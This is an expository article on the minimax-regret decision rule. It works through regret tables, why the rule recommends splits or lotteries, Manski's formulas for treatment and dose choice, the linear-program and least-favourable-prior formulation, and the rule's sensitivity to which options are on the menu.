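# Randomizing and diversifying under the minimax-regret rule

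## Regret tables and what it means to mix options

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when the chooser does not know which is best and has no reliable probabilities. The chooser works out the most that each option could fall short of the best available one, then picks the option for which that shortfall is smallest. The rule grew out of statistics around 1950 as a way to act on limited data. Economists have since applied it to medical treatment and climate policy, and computer scientists have applied it to automated agents whose designers cannot say exactly what the agents should pursue.

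The rule often recommends a mixture of the options rather than a single one. A health service with two treatments and no good way to rank them would give one treatment to some patients and the other to the rest. Someone with a single decision to make would toss a coin, usually a biased one. The short calculation behind both recommendations is easiest to follow in a table.

### States, payoffs and regret

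A *state* is one of the ways the world might be, and the chooser does not know which state is the actual one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes the full list of states as a list of known unknowns; the theory does not help with possibilities the chooser never thought to list. An *option* is anything the chooser could do, and a *payoff* is a number for how good the result of a particular option is in a particular state.

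In an example with two options and two states, option A yields a payoff of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Option B yields 0 in state 1 and 6 in state 2.

| Payoff | State 1 | State 2 | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A is better in state 1 and B in state 2, so the chooser cannot decide from the table alone. Probabilities would settle the choice. If the two states were equally likely, A would yield 5 on average and B would yield 3, so the chooser would take A. The difficulty is *ambiguity*, which means uncertainty about the state that the chooser is unwilling or unable to express as a single probability distribution (the usage goes back to Daniel Ellsberg in 1961). Such unwillingness can be reasonable. Manski (2026) points out in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, in connection with medical trials,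 that statisticians who start from a prior (probabilities assigned before seeing the data) have long struggled to say which priors deserve belief.

One way to choose without probabilities is *maximin*, which picks the option with the highest worst-case payoff. This rule is very cautious, and here it doesn't help us choose between A alone and B alone, because both have a worst-case payoff of zero.

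Minimax regret starts from a different number. The *regret* of an option in a given state is the payoff of the best available option in that state minus the payoff of the option chosen. If w(c, s) stands for the payoff of option c in state s, then

regret of c in s = max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s),

where d runs over everything the chooser could have done. The *maximum regret* of c is the largest value this takes in any state considered possible, and *minimax regret* picks the choice whose maximum regret is smallest. In state 1 the best payoff is 10, so A has regret 0 there and B has regret 10. In state 2 the best payoff is 6, so A has regret 6 and B has none.

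| Regret | State 1 | State 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A is therefore the best single option, with a maximum regret of 6. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) build up the rule in the same steps for an agent whose reward function is uncertain. They point out that, whatever the state turns out to be, no alternative would have done better than the chosen option by more than that option's maximum regret. For A, this means that no alternative would have done better by more than 6.

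Regret leaves out anything that the choice cannot affect. Suppose state 1 brought a windfall of 10 whichever option the chooser had taken. A would then pay 20 and 0, and B would pay 10 and 6. Maximin would now favour B, whose worst payoff is 6. Minimax regret would still pick A, because the windfall raises every payoff in state 1 by the same amount and so leaves the regret table unchanged. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) describes a similar case, in which a player guesses the denomination of a coin and also pays a tax or collects a bonus that depends only on the coin. The tax and the bonus do not affect the player's regret, since no guess can alter them.

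The two rules agree when the best available payoff is the same in every state, because regret is then a constant minus the payoff. When the best available payoff varies across states, the rules can disagree, although people sometimes confuse them.

Regret does depend on which other options are available, which is less comfortable. Suppose we add an option C that has payoffs of −20 in state 1 and 14 in state 2. The best payoff in state 2 rises from 6 to 14, which raises A's regret there to 14 and B's to 8. C has a regret of 30 in state 1. B now has the smallest maximum regret of the three single options, 10, so adding C moves the choice from A to B even though C is not chosen. Herman Chernoff raised this objection early on. Savage compared the rule to a customer who buys a duck instead of a chicken because he hears that the butcher also has geese. He granted that a rule that does this cannot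 claim to find the best option, but replied that nobody had claimed it could.

### Splits and lotteries

So far the chooser has had to choose either A or B alone. A *mix* is any choice that gives positive weight to two or more options. It can be a *split*, which gives different options to different members of a population, or a *lottery*, which draws one option at random and applies it to the whole decision.

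Suppose a health service must choose between treatments A and B for 1,000 patients, and the payoffs in the table are per patient. It gives B to 375 patients and A to the other 625. In state 1, the patients on A get 10 each and the rest get nothing, so the average is 6.25. In state 2, the patients on B get 6 each and the rest get nothing, so the average is 2.25. The best possible average was 10 in state 1 and 6 in state 2, so the regret is 3.75 in either state, well below the 6 the service risks by giving everyone A. Splitting the patients guarantees that some get the wrong treatment, but it removes the risk that all of them do.

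Many decisions can't be divided like this. Savage gives the example of choosing between two unappealing detective stories at a rental library. Besides renting one or the other, he can toss a coin to decide. With a biased coin or a table of random numbers, he can pick the first book with any probability he likes, and each probability is a separate option. The device only has to be independent of the state, so the chance of drawing B must be the same in state 1 as in state 2.

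The standard way to enter a lottery in a regret table is to give it, in each state, its expected payoff, which is the average of the options' payoffs weighted by their chances of being drawn. A lottery that draws B with probability 0.375 then scores 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 0 = 6.25 in state 1 and 0.625 × 0 + 0.375 × 6 = 2.25 in state 2. These scores match those of the split, so the regrets are again 3.75 and 3.75. Savage could adopt this convention because he measured payoffs in utility, a scale on which the chooser wants to maximize expected value whenever there are probabilities to compute it from. But after the draw the chooser holds either A or B outright, with a regret of 0, 6 or 10, so there is real doubt whether an average taken beforehand is the right score for a one-time decision.

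Under the convention, a lottery and a split with the same weights have the same row in the table. The row changes with the weight on B as follows.

| Weight on B | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A alone) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.375 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 (B alone) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

More weight on B means more regret in state 1, and less weight on B means more regret in state 2. At 0.375 the two are equal, so a move in either direction makes one of them worse, and no other mix of A and B can have a maximum regret as low as 3.75. (The general formula for the weight comes from setting the two regrets equal.)

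Maximin can also recommend a mix, but in this example it recommends a different one. It puts 0.625 on B, which secures a payoff of 3.75 in both states. B's payoff in state 2 is only 6, so a chooser who wants a decent payoff there has to put a lot of weight on B. Minimax regret favors A instead, because wrongly passing up A leads to a regret of 10, compared with 6 for wrongly passing up B.

The case for mixing depends on ambiguity. A chooser who had probabilities for the states and wanted only the highest expected payoff would have no reason to mix. If the two states are equally likely, the mix has an expected payoff of 4.25, which is better than B's 3 but worse than A's 5. A mix can never beat the best option in it on this measure, because its expected payoff is a weighted average of the options' expected payoffs.

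Savage gives the example of someone who can take or decline an even-money bet of one unit. Taking it pays 1 or −1, and declining it pays nothing. The chooser therefore has a regret of 1 after taking a losing bet or declining a winning one, and 0 otherwise. Either choice alone risks a regret of 1, but deciding by a fair coin cuts the expected regret to one half whether the bet would win or lose. So the rule recommends a fair coin for every even-money bet whose outcome the chooser treats as uncertain. One of Savage's examples, from the early 1950s, is a bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Most people would have gladly bet against that and thought it foolish to flip a coin. The regret table leaves out how plausible each state is, so the rule ignores even a firm view the chooser has about that.

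### Where the rule came from

The rule descends from the decision theory of the statistician Abraham Wald. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces its development from a 1939 paper. Wald shifted the question from what one may conclude from data, which statisticians had mostly asked, to what one should do. He treated the answer as a function that assigns an action to each possible set of data. He calculated each function's expected loss in each state and proposed choosing the function whose largest expected loss was smallest. Later he noticed that the problem had the same form as the mathematician John von Neumann's two-person games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with Nature as the opponent. He thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as though Nature wished the chooser harm, though he did not suppose it did, because the chooser cannot know what state Nature has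 picked. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) weakened the theory's assumptions so that it covered most of the statistical problems then in the literature, and Wald published a book with the same title in 1950.

Wald used "loss" to mean payoff with the sign reversed, so his rule was maximin. The regret version dates from 1951, when Savage published a long review of Wald's book in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. Savage was modest about the change. In the problems Wald regarded as typical, the best available payoff is zero in every state, so the two versions coincide. Savage had assumed that the regret version was Wald's own until Wald told him otherwise. He disliked the word "regret" because he found it too emotional and because it might suggest that the chooser always learns afterwards how much better they could have done. He called the quantity "loss" instead,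 so the word means different things in his work and Wald's.

Savage explained his preference for regret with an example about a ladder that its owner suspects is defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit either way. Using the old one means a loss of 10 from injuries if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Under maximin, the owner should buy the new ladder, since the worst that can then happen is a loss of 1. Now suppose the owner can test the old ladder first. Under maximin, the owner should still throw it away, however strongly the tests tend to show that it is sound, because acting on a test that might be wrong leaves some chance of injury if the ladder is defective. Savage thought this absurd in a rule meant for statistics, whose purpose is to learn from observation. Buying the new ladder has a regret of 2 if the old one is sound, and using the old one has a regret of 9 if it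 is defective. A reliable test makes both mistakes rarer and so lowers the expected regret in both states, which gives the owner a reason to pay attention to it.

Regan and Boutilier write that Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it, which is a fair summary, though his attitude changed over the years. According to Giocoli, Savage's 1951 review defended the rule, but only for groups. Savage thought that a single person always has some probabilities to go on, whereas the members of a committee or a scientific field may hold different ones and still have to act together. For them, the rule offers a compromise that minimizes the greatest affront to any member's opinion. In *The Foundations of Statistics* he called it at best a rule of thumb. By 1961 he described the minimax theory of statistics as an acknowledged failure, and the preface to the book's 1972 edition lists minimax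 rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics he had been brought up on.

Most of the rule's current supporters do not share his confidence that a person always has usable probabilities. Manski, who has argued for the rule in medicine for two decades, recommends using maximum regret to measure how informative a clinical trial is, because this measure counts both kinds of mistaken treatment and weighs each by the harm it does to patients.

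## Working out the mix between two options

The best mix of A and B under the minimax-regret rule depends on only two numbers: the most by which A could beat B and the most by which B could beat A. Manski proved this in 2007 and has since applied the result to schooling, drug doses and other public decisions.

### The procedure

1. Put bounds on the payoff of each option, meaning the lowest and highest values it takes in any state considered possible.
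2. Find M(A), the most by which A can beat B in any one state.
3. Find M(B), the most by which B can beat A in any one state.
4. Give B the weight M(B)/(M(A) + M(B)), and give A the rest.

The bounds can be crude. A chooser who knows nothing about a new treatment can use the smallest and largest outcomes that are logically possible, as Manski notes in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (2007), and can narrow the range if some of those values seem unrealistic. Data often narrow the range further without reducing it to a single value. Economists call a quantity *partially identified* when even unlimited data of the available kind would only bound it. For example, if 90% of people answer a yes-or-no survey question and 60% of those say yes, the true share of yeses could be anywhere from 54% to 64%, because the missing answers could all be no or all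 be yes. A larger survey with the same response rate would leave that range just as wide.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy when each option can be at its best while the other is at its worst. M(A) is then A's upper bound minus B's lower bound, and M(B) is B's upper bound minus A's lower bound. In the previous section's table, A's payoff ranges from 0 to 10, B's ranges from 0 to 6, and each is highest in the state where the other is 0. So M(A) is 10, M(B) is 6, and the weight on B is 6/16, or 0.375.

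The shortcut goes wrong when the same conditions help or hurt both options. Suppose a farmer can plant two varieties of wheat. In a dry year A yields 4 tonnes per hectare and B yields 3; in a wet year A yields 8 and B yields 11. Subtracting bounds gives 8 − 3 = 5 for M(A) and 11 − 4 = 7 for M(B), and so a weight of 0.58 on B. But these subtractions compare one variety in a wet year with the other in a dry year. In any one year, A leads by at most 1 and B by at most 3, so the correct weight on B is 0.75. With that weight the farmer's maximum regret is 0.75 tonnes per hectare, compared with 1.25 under the shortcut. It's safest to subtract the payoffs state by state before looking for the largest gap.

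### Deriving the weight

Let q be the weight on B. In a state where A is better, the portion q is on the wrong option, so the regret is q times A's lead, and at worst q·M(A). In a state where B is better, the portion 1 − q is on the wrong option, and the regret is at worst (1 − q)·M(B). Therefore

maximum regret of q = the larger of q·M(A) and (1 − q)·M(B).

As q goes from 0 to 1, q·M(A) climbs steadily from 0 to M(A), while (1 − q)·M(B) falls steadily from M(B) to 0. The two lines cross once. To the left of the crossing the chooser can still lower the maximum regret by adding weight to B, and to the right by taking weight away, so the best q is the one at which they are equal:

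q·M(A) = (1 − q)·M(B), which gives q = M(B)/(M(A) + M(B)).

Putting this value back into either side gives the regret that remains:

minimax regret = M(A)·M(B)/(M(A) + M(B)).

A chooser who cannot mix risks a regret of M(B) by taking A alone and M(A) by taking B alone, so the lowest maximum regret available is the smaller of the two. Mixing lowers it further whenever M(A) and M(B) are both positive, meaning that the chooser does not know which option is better. In that case, the mix's maximum regret equals M(A) times a fraction below one, and also M(B) times a fraction below one, so it is smaller than both. If B can never beat A, then M(B) is zero and B gets no weight.

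In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) describes the mix as balancing the error of choosing A when B is better against the error of choosing B when A is better.

The benefit of mixing depends on how close the two errors are in size. Compared with the best single option, mixing cuts maximum regret by a fraction equal to the smaller gap divided by the sum of the gaps. If M(A) and M(B) are equal, the cut is one half, the largest possible. In the A/B table it is 6/16, which takes the maximum regret from 6 to 3.75. If one gap is nine times the other, mixing cuts maximum regret by only a tenth, and a chooser might reasonably prefer the simplicity of a single option.

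### A known status quo and an uncertain innovation

Often the chooser knows one option well from experience and the other hardly at all. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, writes W(A) for the known payoff of the status quo, and L(B) and U(B) for the lowest and highest payoffs that the innovation might have. A can then beat B by at most W(A) − L(B), and B can beat A by at most U(B) − W(A). These two gaps add up to the width of B's range, so

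weight on the innovation = (U(B) − W(A))/(U(B) − L(B)).

In words, the innovation's share is the fraction of its possible range that lies above the status quo.

Manski's example is a school district considering a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school, on top of its existing middle-school curriculum. The district measures success by the average number of high-school grades that pupils complete in the following four years. Experience has shown that this average is 2.7 under the existing curriculum. The district has no evidence about the programme, so it knows only that the average with the programme would be between 0 and 4. The formula gives (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0) = 0.325, so 32.5% of the first year's pupils should attend the programme.

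| Share of pupils in the programme | Regret if the programme's average is 0 | Regret if the programme's average is 4 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 32.5% | 0.8775 | 0.8775 | 0.8775 |
| All | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |

These are limits on the loss, and the actual loss may be much smaller. In Manski's scenario the programme turns out to have an average of 3.1. The first year's pupils then complete 2.83 grades on average, which is 0.27 short of what the district could have achieved by enrolling everyone. (The district can also revise the share as results come in.)

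Public bodies, by contrast, usually keep the status quo until there is considerable evidence for the innovation, treating wrongly adopting something new as a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting it. Manski sees no intrinsic reason for this asymmetry. Without it, though, nearly a third of the pupils attend an untested programme, and whether that is sensible depends a good deal on whether 0 and 4 are the right bounds.

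### Choosing a drug dose

The bounds in the school example come from logic alone, but in medicine a trial and a modest assumption can give narrower ones. Trials of new cancer drugs commonly test the maximum tolerated dose, the highest one with acceptable side effects, and leave smaller doses untested. In *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, published in *Epidemiology* in 2025, Manski (2023) asks how a health planner should treat patients given such limited evidence.

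There are three dose levels, 0, 1 and 2, and the trial covers only 0 and 2. Manski assumes that for every patient a higher dose is at least as likely to prevent the disease and at least as likely to cause an adverse event. He also assumes the trial is large enough to ignore sampling error. A patient with neither the disease nor an adverse event counts as 1, a patient with an adverse event alone as 0.75, one with the disease alone as 0.25, and one with both as 0.

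Manski made up the trial results for illustration. At dose 0, three quarters of patients have the disease and none has an adverse event, for an average payoff of 0.4375. At dose 2, a quarter have the disease but two thirds have an adverse event, for an average of 0.6458. The assumption about doses then limits the possible results for dose 1. At best it prevents as much disease as dose 2 and causes no adverse events, which would give an average of 0.8125. At worst it prevents no disease and causes as many adverse events as dose 2, which would give 0.2708. A larger trial of the same two doses wouldn't narrow this range.

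The planner can rule out dose 0 because dose 2 is better in every state. That leaves a known option, dose 2, and an uncertain one, dose 1, so the formula for an innovation applies. The share on dose 1 is (0.8125 − 0.6458)/(0.8125 − 0.2708) = 0.308. The planner gives dose 1 to about 31% of patients and dose 2 to the other 69%, with a maximum regret of about 0.12. A clinician who has one patient and is not allowed to randomize would choose dose 2, with a maximum regret of 0.167.

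Manski repeats the calculation with different treatment costs, measured on the same scale as the payoffs.

| Treatment cost | Share on dose 0 | Share on dose 1 | Share on dose 2 | Maximum regret of the split | Best single dose (maximum regret) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 2 (0.17) |
| 0.05 per dose level | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 2 (0.22) |
| 0.10 per dose level | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 2 (0.27) |
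| 0.15 per dose level | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 (0.23) |
| 0.30 for dose 2 only | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 (0.17) |

Dose 2 costs twice as much as dose 1 in the middle rows, so as the cost rises, patients at first move from dose 2 to dose 1. At a cost of 0.15 per level, dose 2 is worth less after costs than no treatment, and dose 0 replaces it as the known option in the mix. In the last row, even the clinician with a single patient picks dose 1, which no trial has tested. Many doctors would hesitate to do that, but the results at the other two doses limit how badly dose 1 can do.

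### Expected value and maximin

As the previous section showed, a chooser who has probabilities for the states and wants the highest expected payoff never needs to mix. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, adds that mixing is strictly worse for such a chooser unless the options tie exactly. This assumes that welfare rises linearly with the payoff. A school district that expected a result of 2.6 grades from the programme would enrol nobody, and one that expected 2.8 would enrol everyone. Under minimax regret, by contrast, the share enrolled changes gradually as the bounds change.

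The difference is starkest in Manski's hypothetical epidemic, x-pox. Everyone is infected and will die without treatment. There are two treatments, A and B. Exactly one of them works, and taking both is fatal. A planner who wants to maximize the expected number of survivors, and thinks A has a 51% chance of working, gives everyone A and accepts a 49% chance that the whole population dies. A planner who uses minimax regret gives each treatment to half the population, because M(A) and M(B) are equal, and half are certain to survive. Manski says one can reasonably argue for either policy. The first has a slightly higher expected number of survivors, while the case for the second depends on giving extra weight to avoiding total disaster or on distrusting the 51% estimate.

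Maximin can lead to a mix, but it leads to a single option if both options are at their worst in the same state. In that state a mix yields an average of the two worst payoffs, so the chooser can guarantee at least as much by taking only the option whose worst payoff is higher. This condition holds in every choice between a known status quo and an innovation that might turn out worse. The school district would enrol nobody, even if the programme might raise the average to 10 grades. In the dosage example, a maximin planner gives nobody dose 1.

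In the A/B table, the two options have their worst payoffs in different states, so a mix of them has a positive expected payoff in both states. Under maximin, the chooser equalizes the expected payoffs in the two states, 10(1 − q) and 6q, where q is the weight on B, which gives q = 0.625. Under minimax regret, the chooser equalizes the expected regrets, 10q and 6(1 − q), which gives q = 0.375. The two weights add up to 1 because the regret formulas are the payoff formulas with q and 1 − q swapped.

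Suppose A's payoff in state 1 doubled to 20. Under maximin, the weight on A would fall from 0.375 to 0.23, because less of A would be enough for a decent payoff in state 1. Under minimax regret, it would rise from 0.625 to 0.77, because passing up A would be a bigger mistake. It seems odd to use less of an option because it has become more productive, and this is perhaps the clearest reason to prefer minimax regret for problems of this kind. In the x-pox case, both rules give a weight of one half, because the best available payoff is the same in both states.

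### How the bounds move the answer

The weight depends only on the ratio of M(B) to M(A). If both double, the mix stays the same and the maximum regret doubles. Raising the innovation's highest possible payoff increases its share, and lowering its lowest possible payoff reduces that share, if the other bound stays fixed. With the status quo still at 2.7 grades, the school example changes as follows.

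| Possible average under the programme | Share in the programme | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.325 | 0.88 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 0 to 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 0 to 3 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The lower bound of 0 looks doubtful here. The summer programme adds to the existing curriculum, so the average could fall to 0 only if the programme stopped every pupil from completing even one grade of high school. A district that was sure the average could not fall below 2 would enrol 65% of its pupils, twice the original share.

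For small changes, the bound closer to the status quo has the larger effect. Lowering the upper bound by half a grade reduces the innovation's share by about 0.10, while raising the lower bound by half a grade increases it by only about 0.05. But the distant bound is often the one the chooser knows least about, and it may be wrong by far more than half a grade. If losses have no natural limit, a chooser can push the innovation's share as close to zero as they like by imagining worse and worse results for it.

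The formula uses only two states, the one in which A's lead is largest and the one in which B's lead is largest. The other states can change without affecting the mix, as long as neither lead exceeds its maximum. To check whether the mix depends heavily on a bound, the chooser can describe these two states in words and ask whether each is really possible, then move one bound at a time to another defensible value and recompute the weight.

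Manski recommends a "layered" analysis for the same purpose. The analyst starts with assumptions that nearly everyone would accept, then adds stronger, more debatable ones a layer at a time. The economist Elie Tamer has proposed starting instead from a model with strong assumptions and relaxing the most worrying ones. If the weight changes sharply when a particular assumption is added or removed, that assumption deserves most of the scrutiny.

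Adding such assumptions changes the mix substantially in the dosage example. Suppose the planner is confident that dose 1 achieves at least half of dose 2's reduction in disease. The lower bound for dose 1 then rises to 0.458, and its share of patients rises from 0.31 to 0.47. If the planner is instead confident that dose 1 causes at least half as many adverse events as dose 2, the upper bound for dose 1 falls to 0.729 and its share falls to 0.18.

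A stronger assumption about efficacy would remove the ambiguity. Manski cites modelling studies which suggest that the doses tested in recent immunotherapy trials for melanoma could be cut by at least half without becoming less effective. If that were true of the drug in his example, and dose 1 were half of dose 2, dose 1 could never do worse than dose 2. M(A) would be zero, every patient would get dose 1, and the calculated maximum regret would be zero. But if the modelling were wrong, the loss could be as high as 0.375 per patient, more than three times the maximum regret of the original split.

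## Solving for the mix when there are more than two options

The formula M(B)/(M(A) + M(B)) works because two options leave only one weight to find. With three or more options there are several, and some usually turn out to be zero, but it is rarely obvious in advance which ones. The general method is to treat the decision as a game between the chooser and an opponent who picks the state. Standard software can solve this game exactly if the regret table is not too large.

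### The game and the linear program

The chooser picks the weights on the options, and the opponent picks a state to make the chooser's regret as large as possible. As in Wald's game against Nature, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the game is *zero-sum*. In Mastin, Jaillet and Chin's *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014), the opponent knows the weights but not which option the chooser will draw.

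Let p₁, …, pₙ be the weights on n options, and let r(i, s) be the regret of option i in state s. It is awkward to minimize the maximum regret directly, so the usual trick is to add one more unknown, z, which acts as a ceiling on the regret in every state, and then to push the ceiling down:

minimize z

subject to p₁r(1, s) + … + pₙr(n, s) ≤ z for every state s,

with p₁ + … + pₙ = 1 and no weight below zero.

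Each line only adds up unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, which makes this a *linear program*. For the A/B table, with q as the weight on B, the constraints are 10q ≤ z and 6(1 − q) ≤ z. The lowest possible z is 3.75, at q = 0.375, as before. According to Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, the running time of the fastest known solver grows roughly with the square of the number of options plus states, so a table with hundreds of each is no trouble. (The same program, with policies as the options, applies to an agent that has several candidate objectives.)

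### The least favourable prior

The opponent can also mix, by assigning probabilities to the states. The chooser would respond with the option with the lowest expected regret under those probabilities, so the opponent looks for the probabilities that make this lowest expected regret as high as possible. The figures for the A/B table are below.

| Probability of state 2 | Expected regret of A | Expected regret of B | Lower of the two |
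|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The opponent does best by putting probability 0.625 on state 2 and 0.375 on state 1. Statisticians call this the *least favourable prior*, meaning the probabilities over states that make the smallest achievable expected regret as large as possible. Under this prior, A and B each have an expected payoff of 3.75.

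The opponent's best figure always equals the chooser's, which here is 3.75. Under any prior, a mix's expected regret cannot exceed its maximum regret, since an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Nor can it be lower than the expected regret of the best single option under that prior. So every prior gives a lower bound on the lowest maximum regret the chooser can achieve, and every mix gives an upper bound. By the *minimax theorem*, which von Neumann proved in 1928, the highest lower bound equals the lowest upper bound. Mastin and colleagues derive this from the fact that the opponent's problem is the *dual* of the chooser's linear program, with the roles of options and states exchanged, and that a linear program and its dual have the same best value.

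This gives a quick way to check an answer. If a mix has a maximum regret of 3.75, and under some prior every option has an expected regret of at least 3.75, then no other mix has a lower maximum regret, regardless of how the mix and the prior were found.

The two sets of weights are easy to confuse, especially as 0.625 is both the probability of state 2 and the weight on A. The chooser weights the options so that the states are equally bad, while the opponent weights the states so that the options are equally good. The least favourable prior is better thought of as a threshold, not as a belief that the chooser holds. A chooser who cared only about expected payoff and was sure that state 2 had less than a 62.5% chance would take A outright.

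*Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) explains that a least favourable prior always exists if the number of states is finite, but that the theorem's equality can fail with infinitely many states and also fails if the chooser cannot randomize. In the A/B table, the lowest ceiling for a chooser who cannot mix is 6, while the highest floor is still 3.75.

Without mixing, the rule can pick an option that would not be best under any probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives an example with these regrets.

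| Regret | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A planner who has to choose one option chooses X. But X has a lower expected regret than Z only if state 1 has a probability of at least three quarters, and then Y is far better than X. So a planner who assigned probabilities to the states and maximized expected payoff would never choose X. A planner who can mix leaves X out and uses half Y and half Z, which has a maximum regret of 2.5. We can confirm that nothing does better by using a prior that puts one half on each of states 1 and 2.

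### How many options the mix needs

The best mix never needs more options than there are states, however long the list of options. With two states, each option can be drawn as a point on a graph, with its regret in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its regret in state 2 on the vertical axis. A is at (0, 6) and B is at (10, 0). Mixes of two options lie on the line between them, and mixes of many options fill in a polygon with options at its corners. The best mix cannot be inside the polygon, because the chooser could then reduce the regret in both states by moving down and to the left. It must lie on an edge, and an edge joins only two corners. With three states the polygon becomes a solid, and the best mix lies on one of its flat faces, where every point is a mix of at most three corners. The same pattern holds with more states. Ties sometimes allow a larger mix to do equally well.

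In *Deliberate Randomization under Risk*, Loseto and Lucia (2023) prove a version of the two-state case for a person who has two utility functions and judges each action by whichever gives it the lower value. Such a person never needs to randomize over more than two actions. Loseto and Lucia point out that this is testable, because such a person should never pay for the chance to randomize over a third.

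Likewise, with n options, at most n states are needed to determine the mix, which is why the two-option formula used only two. If a planner lists forty scenarios for a choice among three options, three of those scenarios are enough to determine the mix. Anderson and Zachary prove a more general form of this result and regard it as a serious limitation. Planners like minimax rules because they avoid arbitrary probabilities, but the choice of a few extreme scenarios may be just as arbitrary. The linear program at least identifies the scenarios that deserve the closest scrutiny, which are those with positive probability in the least favourable prior.

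### When a compromise option replaces the mix

With two options, the rule recommends a mix whenever the chooser does not know which is better. But Stoye (2006), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, found that with three or more undominated treatments, the rule may give everyone the same one. A treatment is undominated if no other treatment is at least as good in every state and better in some.

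Suppose there are two states and two specialist options, each of which pays 10 in its own state and 0 in the other. A third option, the compromise, pays c in both states, where c is less than 10. An even mix of the specialists has a regret of 5 in either state, and the compromise has a regret of 10 − c. When c exceeds 5, the compromise has less regret than the mix and gets all the weight. If c is 4, a chooser who can mix gives the compromise no weight, but one who must pick a single option takes it, because its maximum regret is 6 and each specialist's is 10.

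The compromise can compete more easily with an even mix of specialists when there are more states, because with k states and a specialist for each, the mix puts only 1/k of the weight on the right specialist.

| States and specialists | Maximum regret of the even mix | Compromise wins if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

With ten specialists, mixing barely helps, and an option that yields 2 in every state does better. Mixing helps so little because each specialist is useless in nine of the ten states. Mastin and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which each option fails in only one state, a different one for each option. If a failure loses 10, any one of the ten options has a maximum regret of 10, and an even mix cuts this to 1. They prove that mixing can divide maximum regret by at most the number of states, so this is the largest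 reduction possible.

A compromise may also replace only part of the mix. In the A/B table, an option D that pays 5 in state 1 and 4 in state 2 has regrets of 5 and 2, so on its own it is worse than the mix of A and B. But with D available, the best mix is two thirds D, one third A and no B, with a maximum regret of 3.33. The least favourable prior for the A/B table gives a quick test for such cases. Under that prior, A and B each have an expected payoff of 3.75, and D has 0.375 × 5 + 0.625 × 4 = 4.375. A new option that does not raise the best payoff in any state can improve the A/B mix if its expected payoff under the prior is above 3.75, and otherwise the chooser can ignore it.

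Aradillas Fernández and colleagues found the same effect when studying where to run a policy experiment whose results would guide decisions at many other sites. Researchers often choose the site at random, but giving every site an equal chance tended not to be the best mix. The solution sometimes put almost all the weight on one site, for example when that site resembled each target site more closely than any other candidate did.

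### Dependence on the menu

Adding an option can change which single option the rule picks, as Chernoff objected, and allowing mixes does not fix this problem. Suppose the A/B table gains an option C that pays −100 in state 1 and 8 in state 2. The best payoff in state 2 rises from 6 to 8, which adds 2 to the regret of both A and B in that state.

| Regret with C available | State 1 | State 2 | Maximum regret |
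|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| 0.625 A, 0.375 B (the old mix) | 3.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| 0.5 A, 0.5 B (the new mix) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

C gets no weight, since even a small chance of losing 100 is too costly. Yet its presence makes the old mix lopsided, and the chooser has to move weight from A to B until the two states are equally bad again. The weight on B rises from 0.375 to 0.5. A higher payoff for C in state 2 has a stronger effect. If C paid 16 there, the rule would give B all the weight and still give C none. (The formula from the previous section would miss this, because it compares A and B only with each other.)

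Minimax regret violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), the axiom that adding an option the chooser does not take should not change the choice among the others. As a result, no fixed ranking of options can describe a regret minimizer's choices. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player is indifferent among three of her four actions, but when one of those three is removed, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. Theorists therefore describe the rule by listing what it selects from each possible menu, as *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) does.

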